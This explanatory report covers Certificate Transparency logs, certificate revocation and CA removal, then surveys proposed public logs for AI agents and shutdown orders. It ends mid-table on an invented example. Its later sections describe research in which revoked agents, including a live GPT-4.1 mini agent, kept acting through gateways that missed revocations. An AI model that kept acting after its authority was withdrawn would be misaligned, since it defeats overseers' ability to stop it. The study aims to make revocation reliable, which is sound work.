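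*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) formally replaced the original 2013 standard. It has the same purpose, but Treitz knows of no implementation that has adopted it. The logs in use today derive from the 2013 version.

### A tree of eight entries

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The logs use a function called SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into a 32-byte hash. Changing one letter of the input produces a completely different hash, and no publicly known method can find two inputs with the same hash.

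A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose a log holds eight certificates, numbered 0 to 7. The log hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. In the diagram, the digits show which entries each hash covers.

```
                      root
                 /            \
           h0123                h4567
          /     \              /     \
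       h01       h23        h45       h67
      /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
     h0   h1   h2   h3    h4   h5   h6   h7
```

Written out, with || meaning "followed by", the two rules are:

- hash of an entry = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
- hash of a pair = SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)

The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a certificate.

An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. To prove that certificate 5 is there, the log supplies three hashes: h4, h67 and h0123. The person checking already has the certificate and the signed tree head, and does the rest:

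1. Hash certificate 5 to get h5.
2. Combine h4 and h5 to get h45.
3. Combine h45 and h67 to get h4567.
4. Combine h0123 and h4567 to get the root.

If the result matches the root in the signed tree head, certificate 5 is in the log. The checker does not need to see the other seven certificates.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log contains the whole earlier version unchanged. Suppose a monitor saved the tree head when the log had six certificates, 0 to 5. The root was then the hash of h0123 and h45. Now the log has eight certificates, and it supplies h0123, h45 and h67. The monitor combines the first two and checks that they give the old root. It then combines h45 with h67 to get h4567, and h0123 with h4567 to get the new root. If both roots match, the first six certificates are the same as before and in the same order.

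If the operator had secretly replaced certificate 2 in the meantime, the new tree would have a different h0123. No single value of h0123 would then produce both the old root and the new one, so no proof could pass both checks.

These proofs stay small as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. A log with 2^30 entries, a little over a billion, has 30 levels below the root, so an inclusion proof needs 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash. An ordinary phone could check either proof in an instant without storing the log.

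### Split views

A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show them to different parties, which is called a split view. *Gyokuro* (2026), a paper on private lookups in such databases, gives the example of an operator who shows browsers a copy containing a malicious certificate and monitors a copy without it. Each copy has a valid tree and valid proofs, so neither browsers nor monitors detect the problem.

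An operator that shows different copies of the log to different users has to sign a tree head for each copy. Two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove misbehaviour, and the operator cannot deny it because it signed both. But somebody has to obtain both tree heads. Laurie, Langley and Kasper wanted everyone who uses the logs to "gossip", meaning exchange tree heads, but left the method to a later document. Treitz still describes gossip as an academic proposal.

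Browsers could instead request an inclusion proof for every certificate they receive, but Treitz found no major browser that does this. One reason is privacy, because each request reveals to the log's operator which website the user is visiting.

Chrome uses a compromise called receipt auditing. Users who opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates and receipts they come across, and Google checks that the logs contain them. Google therefore learns part of those users' browsing history.

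Treitz tested these arrangements with Tamarin, a program that searches a formal model of a system for possible attacks. If the logs are honest, the basic scheme correctly identifies the authority behind a false certificate. If a log hides the entry from monitors, the authority can escape blame. Receipt auditing prevents this, but gossip does not. An operator can evade gossip, for example, by issuing a receipt and then leaving the certificate out of every copy of the log, so that all the tree heads agree. The auditing guarantee covers only certificates that participating users report, and it depends on an honest auditor.

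Browsers get some further protection by requiring receipts from more than one operator. An operator that hides a certificate then needs a second operator to hide it too, or the certificate will appear in the second log. Newer transparency logs also use witnesses, independent parties that countersign a tree head only after checking that it extends the last one they signed.

All of these defences need a channel that the log's operator does not control. *Fortress* (2026) explains that if two users can communicate only through the server they are auditing, the server can alter their messages so that they never discover differences in what it shows them. A regulator that ran both the log of its orders and the only forum for complaints about it would have similar power.

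A log's uptime matters for security because an operator can help conceal a split view by claiming to be offline when someone who might detect it asks for a tree head. Sleevi made this point in a discussion of Google's own logs, *November 2015 Google ‘pilot’ and ‘aviator’ logged 3 certs with invalid signatures* (2016). According to Acer's *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (2025), Chrome now requires logs to be available 99% of the time and their contents to be correct 100% of the time. Its engineers aim to respond to any incident within 24 hours.

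### How operators run logs today

The original design became expensive as the web grew. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013, as Aas (2025) writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. Its older logs kept their entries in large databases, and the annual cloud bill approached seven figures. Monitors reading a whole log sometimes overloaded it. When operators limited download speeds to prevent this, monitors took longer to find rogue certificates.

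In 2023 the engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed static logs, which store the tree in small files called tiles. Each full tile holds 256 hashes or certificates. Because the tiles are static, an ordinary file server can deliver them, and caches can keep copies near readers. Readers can assemble the proofs themselves, so the log no longer has to compute an answer to each request.

Static logs also changed when the receipt is sent. Let's Encrypt's version collects submissions for up to a second, adds them to the tree as a batch and only then returns the receipts. The software's announcement, *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, reports an average wait of about 0.7 seconds and a maximum of 1.5 seconds. A receipt from such a log confirms that the entry is already in the tree, so the operator cannot forget to add it later. The static format itself does not strictly guarantee this.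 McPherrin pointed out in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (2025) that an operator could still publish the tiles and tree head after sending the receipt.

The move to static logs has been quick. Chrome at first accepted a receipt from a static log only alongside one from the older type of log, in case the new software failed or monitors could not read the new logs. By November 2025, three operators had static logs that were approved, and in *Discussion: removal of one-6962-log requirement*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping the condition. Chrome's current policy no longer includes it. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists only static logs as still running.

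Each log accepts certificates that expire within a certain window, and its operator can shut it down after that. *DigiCert - Shutdown old 2024 and 2025 logs* (Roos, 2026) gave nine days' notice of one such closure, and Valsorda asked for copies of the logs that a volunteer archive had not yet captured. Closing old logs is tolerable for certificates, which stop working when they expire. Appeals and lawsuits over an AI shutdown could last for years, so operators would need a firmer duty to preserve logs of those decisions.

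### When a log fails

Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter, counted 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log's useful life. The categories come from his talk *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal to the log |
|---|---|---|
| The log issued a receipt but never added the entry | 6 | 6 |
| The log added entries after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
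| The log was offline for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed conflicting tree heads | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
| Someone compromised the signing key | 1 | 1 |

Most of these failures had ordinary causes, such as logs accepting certificates faster than they could merge them, or databases breaking and being hard to repair. In 2016 an operator reused a real log's key for a test log, which produced conflicting tree heads signed with the same key. Ayer does not attribute any of the failures to an operator deliberately hiding a certificate, though he lists four causes as unknown. He estimates that better software and storage would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the 23 failures.

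A single wrong bit can end a log. On June 30, 2021, Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of a log called Yeti 2022 and found that they did not produce the root in its signed tree head. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) describes tracing the problem to one entry. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had flipped one bit of that entry's hash just before the operator signed the tree head. The operator could not repair the log without either finding a certificate that matched the damaged hash, which is practically impossible, or signing a second tree head that contradicted the first. Browsers stopped relying on the log for new certificates.

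No website went down as a result, because each affected certificate also contained a receipt from another log. The same backup helped in March 2025, when DigiCert, a large American certificate authority, lost entries from its Nessie 2025 log because of an overloaded database. DigiCert recommended retiring the log within days, as Blevins reported in *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025).

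When an attacker compromised the key of another DigiCert log in 2020, DigiCert stopped accepting entries on May 3 and announced that the log would retire on May 19 (DigiCert, 2020). The Chrome team explained in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that it treats nearly every incident as if it were intentional. Outsiders often cannot tell a fault from a cover-up, so this policy is reasonable even though it may seem harsh on an unlucky operator. Chrome can be this strict because, with the backup receipts, retiring a log does little harm to anyone else.

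### Why authorities comply

Browser makers enforce the scheme in their browsers. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a typical certificate valid for up to 180 days must contain receipts from two logs, and one valid for longer needs three. The receipts must come from at least two operators, and at least one of the logs must still be in good standing. Chrome rejects certificates that do not meet these conditions. Treitz found that Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave also enforce Certificate Transparency. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, updated its requirements for log operators in October 2025. Wilson (2025) said in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* that the update would keep the requirements aligned with those of other browsers.

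An authority that refused to log its certificates would soon lose its customers, because visitors could not open their websites. Under current browser rules, whoever broke into DigiNotar would have had to log the false Google certificate, which Google could then have found within a day, or use an unlogged certificate that browsers would reject.

According to DigiCert, Google first applied the requirement in 2015 to extended-validation certificates, for which authorities make the most thorough identity checks, and extended it to the other types in April 2018. An authority could still issue an unlogged certificate for purposes other than browsing. But since June 15, 2026, the *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required the authorities Chrome trusts to log the precertificate before issuing any website certificate. Chrome may remove an authority that doesn't comply from its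 list of trusted authorities.

Chrome deliberately stops enforcing the requirement if it has not received a new list of approved logs for 70 days. Otherwise, an old copy of the browser would reject good certificates whose receipts came from logs missing from its list. The drawback is that people with badly outdated browsers lose the protection.

The process adds very little delay. The authority gets its receipt within a second or two, and the browser can check the signature without contacting the log. No official has to approve an entry. An agency could probably log an emergency order against an AI system just as fast, before or at the moment the order takes effect. Enforcement would be harder to copy, because it works only if the recipient, such as a cloud host, refuses to act on an order without a receipt. In a real emergency, a host might be right to act anyway.

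### What the logs leave to others

Certificate Transparency detects false certificates but does not prevent them. A certificate with valid receipts can still be fraudulent, and browsers will accept it until someone notices and acts. Treitz cites Symantec, once a major certificate authority, whose rogue certificates turned up in the logs, but even there the logs only supplied the evidence. If nobody is watching a domain, a false certificate for it can go unnoticed in the public logs for as long as it remains valid.

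The log checks that a certificate's signatures lead back to an accepted authority, and it may accept a certificate that has expired. It does not check whether the certificate is legitimate, which normally only the domain's owner knows. A log of shutdown orders would likewise not check whether an order was right.

The logs record that a certificate was issued but not whether it was later revoked. When an authority revokes a certificate, the log entry doesn't change, and browsers have to check separate revocation lists. A researcher can use the logs to count every certificate issued for a domain, but not to find out how many the authority later revoked or why.

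## How certificates are revoked and certificate authorities removed

Certificate authorities sometimes have to revoke a certificate before it expires, for instance because someone has stolen the website's private key. The website can still present the revoked certificate, so revocation protects users only if their browsers detect it. Browser makers can also stop trusting the certificates an authority issues. Either step can take working websites offline, and in most cases no outside body hears appeals.

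### How browsers learn of a revocation

The oldest method is the revocation list, a signed file containing the serial numbers of the certificates an authority has revoked. The CA/Browser Forum (2026), where authorities and browser makers set common standards, requires an authority to publish a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation. But lists can be very long, and fetching one before opening a page would be slow.

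Online status checks let a browser check with the authority whether a single certificate had been revoked. Each request revealed which website the user was visiting. If no answer came, most browsers opened the page anyway, because otherwise a fault at the authority would have blocked access to all its customers' websites. An attacker who could intercept a user's traffic could usually block the answer, so the check tended to fail when the user most needed it. The CA/Browser Forum made these checks optional in 2024, and Let's Encrypt shut down its service in August 2025. Microsoft heard only approval from authorities when it dropped its own requirement, according to the Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 64 Meeting in Tokyo, Japan* (2025).

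Browser makers now collect the lists themselves and send users a compressed version. Chrome's version contains only selected revocations. Firefox uses a system called CRLite, which aims to cover them all. Its original design works like this:

1. Mozilla gathers the authorities' revocation lists and uses the Certificate Transparency logs to find every unexpired certificate.
2. It puts the revoked certificates into a filter, a compact data structure that recognises everything put into it but sometimes also matches other items by mistake.
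3. It tests every good certificate against the filter and puts the mistaken matches into a second, smaller filter.
4. It tests the revoked certificates against the second filter, puts any mistaken matches into a third, and continues until no mistakes remain.

A certificate that does not match the first filter is good. One that matches the first but not the second is revoked, and one that matches the first two but not the third is good. The answers are exact only because the logs supply a nearly complete list of certificates to test. Firefox turned CRLite on for desktop users in 2025, using a newer, more compact type of filter.

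Revoking a certificate has no effect in a browser until the browser receives the update. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026), Liu, Yu and Zhang found that AI agents' credentials have the same weakness.

### The 24-hour and five-day deadlines

Under the current rules, a certificate authority has one of two deadlines for revoking a certificate, depending on the fault. The CA/Browser Forum (2018) rewrote the deadlines in a ballot proposed by Mozilla.

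| Deadline | Main grounds |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | The customer asks; someone else has the private key or can easily compute it; the check of who controls the domain was unreliable |
| Five days | Someone misused the certificate; it contains false information or breaks a technical rule; the customer broke its agreement or lost the legal right to the domain |

Certificates that last only a few days are exempt, because they soon expire anyway.

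When someone reports a problem with a certificate, the certificate authority must investigate and send preliminary findings to that person and the certificate's holder within 24 hours. It then discusses a revocation date with them, which cannot be later than the revocation deadline. Most entries on the revocation list include a standard code that briefly gives the reason, such as a compromised key.

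The rules provide no appeal and no equivalent of a stay. They forbid authorities to list a certificate as suspended, and a revoked certificate must stay on the revocation list until it expires. The holder's remedy is to get a new certificate. A website with automatic renewal can do this in minutes, so even a mistaken revocation does it little harm. An AI developer whose model has been shut down cannot replace it as easily.

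### DigiCert's missing underscore

In July 2024 DigiCert discovered that it had been checking some domains incorrectly. A customer can prove that it controls a domain by adding a random value from the certificate authority to the domain's public settings. If the value is used as a subdomain name, the rules require an underscore in front of it. A system DigiCert introduced in 2019 sometimes left the underscore out.

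Some services let the public create subdomains but reserve names that begin with an underscore. If the random value has no underscore prefix, a user of such a service could register it as a subdomain and might obtain a certificate for the whole service. A commenter explained this risk on DigiCert's public incident report, *Random value in CNAME without underscore prefix* (2024). DigiCert had at first described the danger as a chance match between a random value and a real name, which is practically impossible.

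The fault affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers. Some of the certificates were probably sound, but DigiCert had not recorded which ones had the underscore, so it decided to revoke them all. It also admitted that it had not taken outside warnings seriously when they did not identify particular certificates.

An unreliable domain check falls under the 24-hour rule. DigiCert filed its first public report at 02:17 UTC on July 29. It took about 20 more hours to list the certificates and notify customers, and then started counting the 24 hours. Critics argued that the clock had started earlier. Many customers missed the notice, and some mistook the email for phishing. Most customers still replaced certificates by hand. On July 30, DigiCert (2024) announced that some operators of critical infrastructure could not replace all their certificates in time without interrupting services.

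### The Alegeus restraining order

That day Alegeus, which runs payment systems for American healthcare benefits, sued DigiCert in a federal court in Utah. It argued that the revocation would break its contract with DigiCert, and asked for a temporary restraining order. A judge can grant such an order without hearing the other side, to prevent harm until a hearing.

The applicant has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that it is likely to win, that the balance of hardship favours it and that the order is in the public interest. *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a CA/Browser Forum presentation by the general counsel of DigiCert's rival Sectigo, summarises Alegeus's argument that people would lose access to their healthcare accounts, while DigiCert, whose mistake had caused the problem, would lose nothing by waiting a week. Alegeus also had to coordinate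 the change with hundreds of clients, and its contracts generally promised them much more than a day's notice, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024).

The court granted the order before DigiCert could respond, about an hour after Alegeus asked for it, according to DigiCert's lawyers. The order barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for seven days or until a hearing. Alegeus had given the judge its main contract with DigiCert, which did not mention revocation. DigiCert says this contract incorporated separate terms that let the company revoke certificates without notice, but Alegeus had not filed those terms.

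The order covered 72 certificates, fewer than one in a thousand of those affected. Within an hour of receiving it, DigiCert postponed the whole revocation to August 3. According to DigiCert's report on the delay, *Delayed revocation of 1910322* (2024), the order was only part of the reason; the company had also spent much of that day discussing critical infrastructure with browser makers. Until then it had refused every request for more time. Once it allowed an exception, many more requests arrived, and its staff could not tell exceptional cases from ordinary ones. They gave the extra time to all customers except those who had already finished.

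DigiCert helped Alegeus replace its certificates, and on August 2 the two companies jointly asked the court to lift the order. The court lifted it the next day, and DigiCert finished revoking all 83,267 certificates that evening. The lawyers' statement is inconsistent about whether DigiCert revoked Alegeus's own certificates before or after the court lifted the order.

### A deadline without exceptions meets a court

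The 24-hour rule protects visitors to affected websites, none of whom were in court. Alegeus's clients faced a definite loss the same day, while the danger to visitors was only possible. A judge who hears one side for an hour will usually act to prevent the definite loss.

A reader of the blog post on the lawsuit reasonably objected to revoking these certificates because Alegeus had just confirmed in court that it had wanted them, so they were clearly not in the hands of an impostor. In *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*, a public discussion begun by Ladd (2024), the engineer Matt Palmer replied that whoever says an improperly checked certificate is safe must prove it, and pointed out that reckless drivers lose their licences before they cause a crash.

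The reader had the better argument about the 72 Alegeus certificates. But DigiCert's attempt to sort its customers' requests showed that it could not have examined 6,807 customers in a day. A certificate authority that wants to allow exceptions needs to have a test for them and staff to apply it before an emergency starts.

The Forum's rules also require authorities to obey the law. Brian Holland, Sectigo's general counsel, told the Tokyo meeting that an authority could not safely ignore a court order, even one granted wrongly. He said that asking a US federal court to lift such an order takes at least two days. By then, the customer who obtained it has already delayed revocation past a 24-hour deadline.

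Palmer warned that browser makers might respond by making the deadline so short that no customer could reach a court in time. Another commenter thought DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling anyone. Both ideas would prevent lawsuits by taking notice away from customers, including those with good reasons for needing more time.

### How browser makers and the Forum responded

Chrome's staff told DigiCert that they had no power to grant exceptions because no single company owns the rules. DigiCert had to weigh the risks itself and publicly explain any delay. Chrome's staff accepted that customers faced real difficulties and said the delay alone would not lead to punishment. In practice, a certificate authority can therefore miss the deadline if it publicly explains its decision and accepts that browser makers may later hold the delay against it. Chrome has since repeated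 that delays must not become routine, and DigiCert has told customers that it will not delay again.

Ben Wilson, who runs Mozilla's programme for certificate authorities, acknowledged that authorities cannot disobey courts. He proposed that their contracts require customers to cooperate with revocation deadlines. In *VOTING PERIOD* (2025), he also proposed a rule requiring every authority to prepare a plan for mass revocation and test it each year, as Mozilla already did. The rule passed with 29 of the 30 participating authorities voting for it (Zacharopoulos, 2025, *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC089*).

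Holland wanted the Forum to go further by requiring authorities to challenge restraining orders and perhaps publishing the names of customers who seek them. DigiCert objected to a related idea, banning such customers, because it would punish them for using their legal rights. Some members doubted that the Forum was the right place for the subject, according to minutes from the CA/Browser Forum (2025).

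Shorter certificate lifetimes may do more than any of these rules to get certificates revoked on time. The maximum will fall to 47 days by 2029, according to CyberInsider's *TLS certificate lifespans to be gradually reduced to 47 days by 2029*. Customers who have to replace certificates that often will need to automate the work, which will make a 24-hour deadline much easier to meet. The CA/Browser Forum may also relax the deadlines for minor faults. In March 2026, its members discussed letting authorities revoke certificates later, or not at all, when the authorities break their own promises that are stricter than the common rules (CA/Browser Forum, 2026).

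### Removing a whole authority

Each browser maker decides which certificate authorities its software trusts. When an authority breaks the rules, it has to publish an incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker, explaining what happened and how it will prevent a repeat. Anyone can question the authority there, and browser makers use its answers to judge it.

Symantec's removal began in January 2017, when Andrew Ayer reported that the logs contained more than a hundred certificates that Symantec should not have issued. Symantec found 127 in its first investigation. Google then learned that Symantec had let outside partners approve certificates without adequate supervision, and said it could no longer rely on the checks behind at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated and misleading, and maintained that the number was 127. Mozilla published a list of the alleged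 failures, and Symantec replied publicly.

Google softened its first proposal after months of discussion. Under the final plan, a different authority had to take over issuing Symantec's certificates by December 2017. In April 2018, Chrome stopped trusting those issued before June 2016, and in October 2018 it stopped trusting the rest of the old ones. Customers had time to move, but many had to replace certificates that would otherwise have kept working. DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business during this period.

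Entrust lost its status as a trusted certificate authority because it failed to fix its mistakes. In March 2024 it found that more than 26,000 certificates lacked a required link to its policies, and it initially refused to revoke them. Mozilla listed this and other failures in a public summary and asked Entrust to explain them. Entrust admitted errors and promised reforms, then revised its reply after commenters criticised it. On June 27 Google announced that it would remove the company, citing "a pattern of compliance failures, unmet improvement commitments" and a lack of measurable progress. Palmer contrasted Entrust's promises with the response of Let's Encrypt, which had once missed a deadline and then built a free tool that tells websites when to replace their certificates early.

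Chrome continued to trust any Entrust certificate with a log receipt dated on or before November 11, 2024, and rejected those logged later. Existing certificates worked until they expired, within about a year, so website owners could switch to another authority at their next renewal. Relying on the receipt's date also makes backdating harder. An authority chooses the issue date it writes in a certificate, and in 2016 browser makers caught the Chinese authority WoSign backdating certificates to evade a ban. An outside log signs the receipt, so an authority can't backdate it without the log's help.

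Google used the same method against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off of July 31, 2025. Phased removal suits a careless authority. If an intruder controlled the authority's systems, as at DigiNotar, a browser maker would have to reject the existing certificates at once.

### Who reviews the browser makers?

Browser makers are private companies, and a certificate authority they remove cannot appeal to an independent body within the system. It could sue, but a court might take years, and the authority's customers would leave long before it ruled. Google's position is especially awkward because it makes the leading browser and also runs a certificate authority.

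Defenders of the system reply that the public record discourages browser makers from acting unfairly. Browser makers base their decisions largely on published reports, which rivals and researchers can check, and each company decides separately. Mozilla and Apple also acted against Entrust, which suggests that Google did not act merely out of a grudge.

The record has disciplined authorities. DigiCert twice said that the Alegeus order covered a single certificate, then corrected the number to 72 after questions from Sectigo's compliance chief, Tim Callan. In November 2024 DigiCert's lawyers had threatened legal action over Callan's comments. Sectigo published the lawyers' letter the following February in *Threat of legal action to stifle Bugzilla discourse* (2025). Mozilla warned against actions that discourage people from speaking, and Chrome called intimidation unacceptable. DigiCert said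 it regretted the letter and promised not to threaten participants over their comments again, except in exceptional circumstances.

There is less evidence that the record restrains browser makers. DigiCert had also missed a five-day deadline in May 2024, yet it remained trusted while Entrust did not. One commenter asked whether DigiCert was too big to fail. The difference may be justified, since Google says it considers each authority's whole history, and DigiCert did revoke everything within days. Outsiders can compare the two companies' records, but they cannot make Google explain why it treated the companies differently.

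The people and companies who create the record have interests too. Sectigo, which questioned DigiCert most persistently, agreed to buy Entrust's public certificate business in 2025. At the Tokyo meeting, Amazon's Trevoli Ponds-White worried that a handful of anonymous commenters were driving policy. Wilson answered that whether a comment makes sense matters more to him than who wrote it.

European law already provides an outside review for one class of certificates. Under Regulation 2024/1183, browsers must recognise the website certificates of authorities that national regulators have approved. A browser maker with substantiated security concerns can take measures against such certificates before any review, but must promptly send a written explanation to the regulator, the European Commission, the authority and the certificate's holder. The regulator then investigates. If it leaves the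 certificate's approved status in place, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

### Logging revocations themselves

A revocation list is a poor historical record because the certificate authority can remove an entry once the certificate expires, and a dishonest authority could show different lists to different users. Several researchers have therefore proposed putting revocations in a transparency log.

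An ordinary log can prove that an entry is present, but a browser usually needs proof that a certificate is not on the list of revoked ones. In 2012 Ben Laurie and Emilia Kasper, who co-wrote the Certificate Transparency standard, proposed a tree with a fixed place for every possible certificate. The certificate's hash determines its place, which holds a 1 if the certificate is revoked and a 0 otherwise. A 256-bit hash gives 2^256 places, far too many to store. But nearly all hold a 0, and a branch containing only 0s always has the same hash at a given level, so the operator needs to store only the branches that contain revocations. The hashes along the path from a certificate's place to the root prove whether the certificate is revoked.

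CTng, a design first published in 2021 by Kong, James and colleagues, detects certificate authorities that show different people conflicting revocation information. Each authority regularly signs a summary of which of its certificates are revoked. Independent monitors exchange these summaries, and two conflicting ones signed for the same period prove that the authority cheated. Otherwise, the monitors sign the summary too. Browsers accept it only if at least f + 1 monitors have signed it, where f is the largest number of monitors that the designers assume could be dishonest. If f is 8, for example, nine signatures guarantee that at least one honest monitor has checked the summary. Browsers can download the signed summaries in advance, so they do not have to reveal which sites their users visit.

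CTng is still a research prototype. Its summaries use one bit per certificate, which is enough for a browser, but the holder cannot learn from it why the authority revoked the certificate. Anyone contesting the decision would still need the authority's incident report.

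## Public logs for AI agents and models

Engineers have started to adapt transparency logs to AI agents. One log is running at the domain registrar GoDaddy, and the others are still drafts or proposals. Their designers have focused mostly on proving that an event took place and less on recording why an agent lost its registration, and none has set up a way to appeal.

### Running systems and proposals

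The general standard is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) treats Certificate Transparency as one case of a broader design. An issuer signs a statement about a product, usually a piece of software. The log's operator checks the signature, checks the statement against the log's entry rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify offline.

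Parts of this design would suit shutdown orders well. The operator has to record its entry rules in the log, so it cannot quietly change which orders it accepts. It must also add a statement before it releases the receipt, whereas the original certificate logs could send a receipt first and add the entry later. But if its signing key is stolen, an operator may roll the log back to an earlier point and start again with a new key. Outsiders would need their own copies of the log to check that no orders were lost.

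*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) applies the standard to AI agents. The draft, known as AGTP-LOG, is part of a proposed protocol for agents' internet traffic. A "governance platform" gives each agent a permanent identity and keeps a log that only the platform can write to. It must log when it issues an identity and when it suspends an agent, reinstates it, marks it as outdated or revokes it. Each of these entries, except the one for issuing an identity, also includes a free-text "operator-supplied reason".

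Hood presents this last rule as a strength because it stops an agent from forging or deleting its own history. But in a dispute over a shutdown, the platform's conduct is in question, and the platform makes the decision, writes the reason and runs the log. Hood acknowledges that a compromised operator could refuse valid entries, backdate them or show different people different logs. Independent witnesses could catch some of this, but he leaves the rules for them to a later version.

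The draft also has a circular step. A new agent's log entry must contain the agent's identifier, which the platform can compute only after it has the receipt for that entry. AGTP-LOG is Hood's individual submission, and no IETF group has adopted it. It was due to expire on November 27, 2026, unless renewed.

GoDaddy's log is part of the Agent Name Service (ANS), which ties each version of an agent to a web domain. As the registration authority, GoDaddy checks that the applicant controls the domain, issues certificates and records the registration. An agent becomes active once its log entry exists, according to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*. *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* (Rudra, 2026) reported in November that the project had moved to that foundation, which hosts open-source software. The specifications are still "drafts under active development", according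 to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* counts about half a dozen competing proposals for finding and identifying agents, and by September the IETF had not formed a working group to choose among them.

Under the rules in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), the registration authority logs every revocation. The company that hosts the agent usually requests the revocation, for example when retiring the agent, and gives a reason code and a comment. The authority must also revoke a registration when the domain passes to someone else. The draft's sample log entry, which is for a new registration, has no field for reasons, so the public may never learn why a registration was revoked. According to GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a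 digital passport*, the service also automatically revokes an old version 24 to 72 hours after a new one replaces it, though the draft sets no such timetable.

ANS also has a form of delisting, called suppression. Independent monitors compare an agent's public records with the log. If several of them report the same mismatch, with cryptographic proof, the authority checks it and publishes a suppression notice, and directories remove the agent. Requiring several reports protects the owner against a malicious monitor. The authority can reverse a suppression but not a revocation. Courtney and colleagues leave dispute arbitration to future work, so an owner who thinks the authority made a mistake cannot appeal to anyone else.

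The fourth scheme, *AI Deployment Authorisation*, is only a proposal. A certifying authority would score each use of a high-risk AI system on five measures, including risk, human control and the quality of its records, and every score would have to reach a threshold. The authority could revoke a certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved inaccurate, the system changed beyond its approved scope or regulators raised the thresholds. Each certificate would contain a hash of the file behind the approval. The proposal includes no similar hash for the reasons behind a revocation, and no appeal. It would also let insurers and infrastructure operators end an authorisation, and some of them could have a commercial interest in doing so.

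| Scheme | Status | Who writes entries | Revocations in the log | Reasons in the log | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCITT | Published standard | Any issuer the operator accepts | If the issuer submits them | Optional | None |
| AGTP-LOG | One author's draft | The platform that registers the agents | Yes | Yes, as free text | None |
| Agent Name Service | Running, on draft specifications | The registration authority | Yes | Unclear; the revocation request contains a code | None yet |
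| AI Deployment Authorisation | Proposal | Unspecified, presumably the certifying authority | Yes | Unclear | None |

### Why a logged revocation may not stop an agent

Agents often act through gateways, which are servers that check an agent's permissions before passing its requests to a database or another tool. To save time, each gateway keeps its own copy of the permissions. A revocation takes full effect only after every gateway has updated its copy, and the log entry does not show whether that has happened.

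Liu and colleagues tested what happens when some gateways miss a revocation notice. They set up 16 cloud servers, eight of them gateways. Two others, A and B, received revocation notices, and each passed them on to four gateways. In every trial, the researchers revoked an agent's session and then sent 225 requests, each of which would create a file or add a row to a database. They did this under normal conditions, then with a firewall rule that cut server B off from its gateways, and again after removing the rule, though in half the rounds the trial with the firewall rule came first. They ran 30 rounds and repeated the experiment on a second set of 16 servers.

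Under normal conditions, the gateways refused all 225 requests. With the firewall rule in place, server B acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways still carried out 112 of the 225 requests (49.78%). After the repair, the gateways again refused every request. The numbers were the same in every round because the researchers had assigned exactly 112 requests to those four gateways. The experiment therefore shows that a revocation can fail after a server has acknowledged and stored it, but not how often this happens in practice.

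The researchers also tried a live agent that chose its own next step. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. In 20 runs with a complete revocation, the agent made 31 further calls and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs with an incomplete revocation, the gateways allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes to files or databases.

A revocation that reaches every gateway can still come too late for work the agent has already handed to another system. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that has queued a job with another provider and made a reservation there. Its operator cancels the task, revokes the credential and sees the program exit, yet the provider can still act on the reservation. In the paper's small test suite, a scheduled action took effect in all three runs where the operator only cancelled the task or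 withdrew the agent's authority. The action failed when the operator also blocked it at the point where it would take effect. The paper recommends reporting a shutdown as "indeterminate" until every part of the system has confirmed it.

Revocation can also cut off too many agents. Two agents may separately authorise the same specialist agent, which should keep working if only one of them withdraws. In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) replayed 500 records of agent workflows, made by running 25 set-ups 20 times each. In 320 cases, a rule that revokes everything downstream would have cut off a shared agent that still had valid authority from elsewhere. A rule that covers only one organisation's agents misses agents at other organisations whose only authority came through the revoked link.

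### A log entry for a shutdown order

Suppose a regulator learns that outsiders can trick a payment agent, Courier 3.1, into sending them money. The regulator orders the agent's cloud host to stop running it. The agent, the regulator and the statute in this example are invented.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | National AI Regulator, with its digital signature |
| Legal basis | AI Safety Act, section 12 (emergency orders) |
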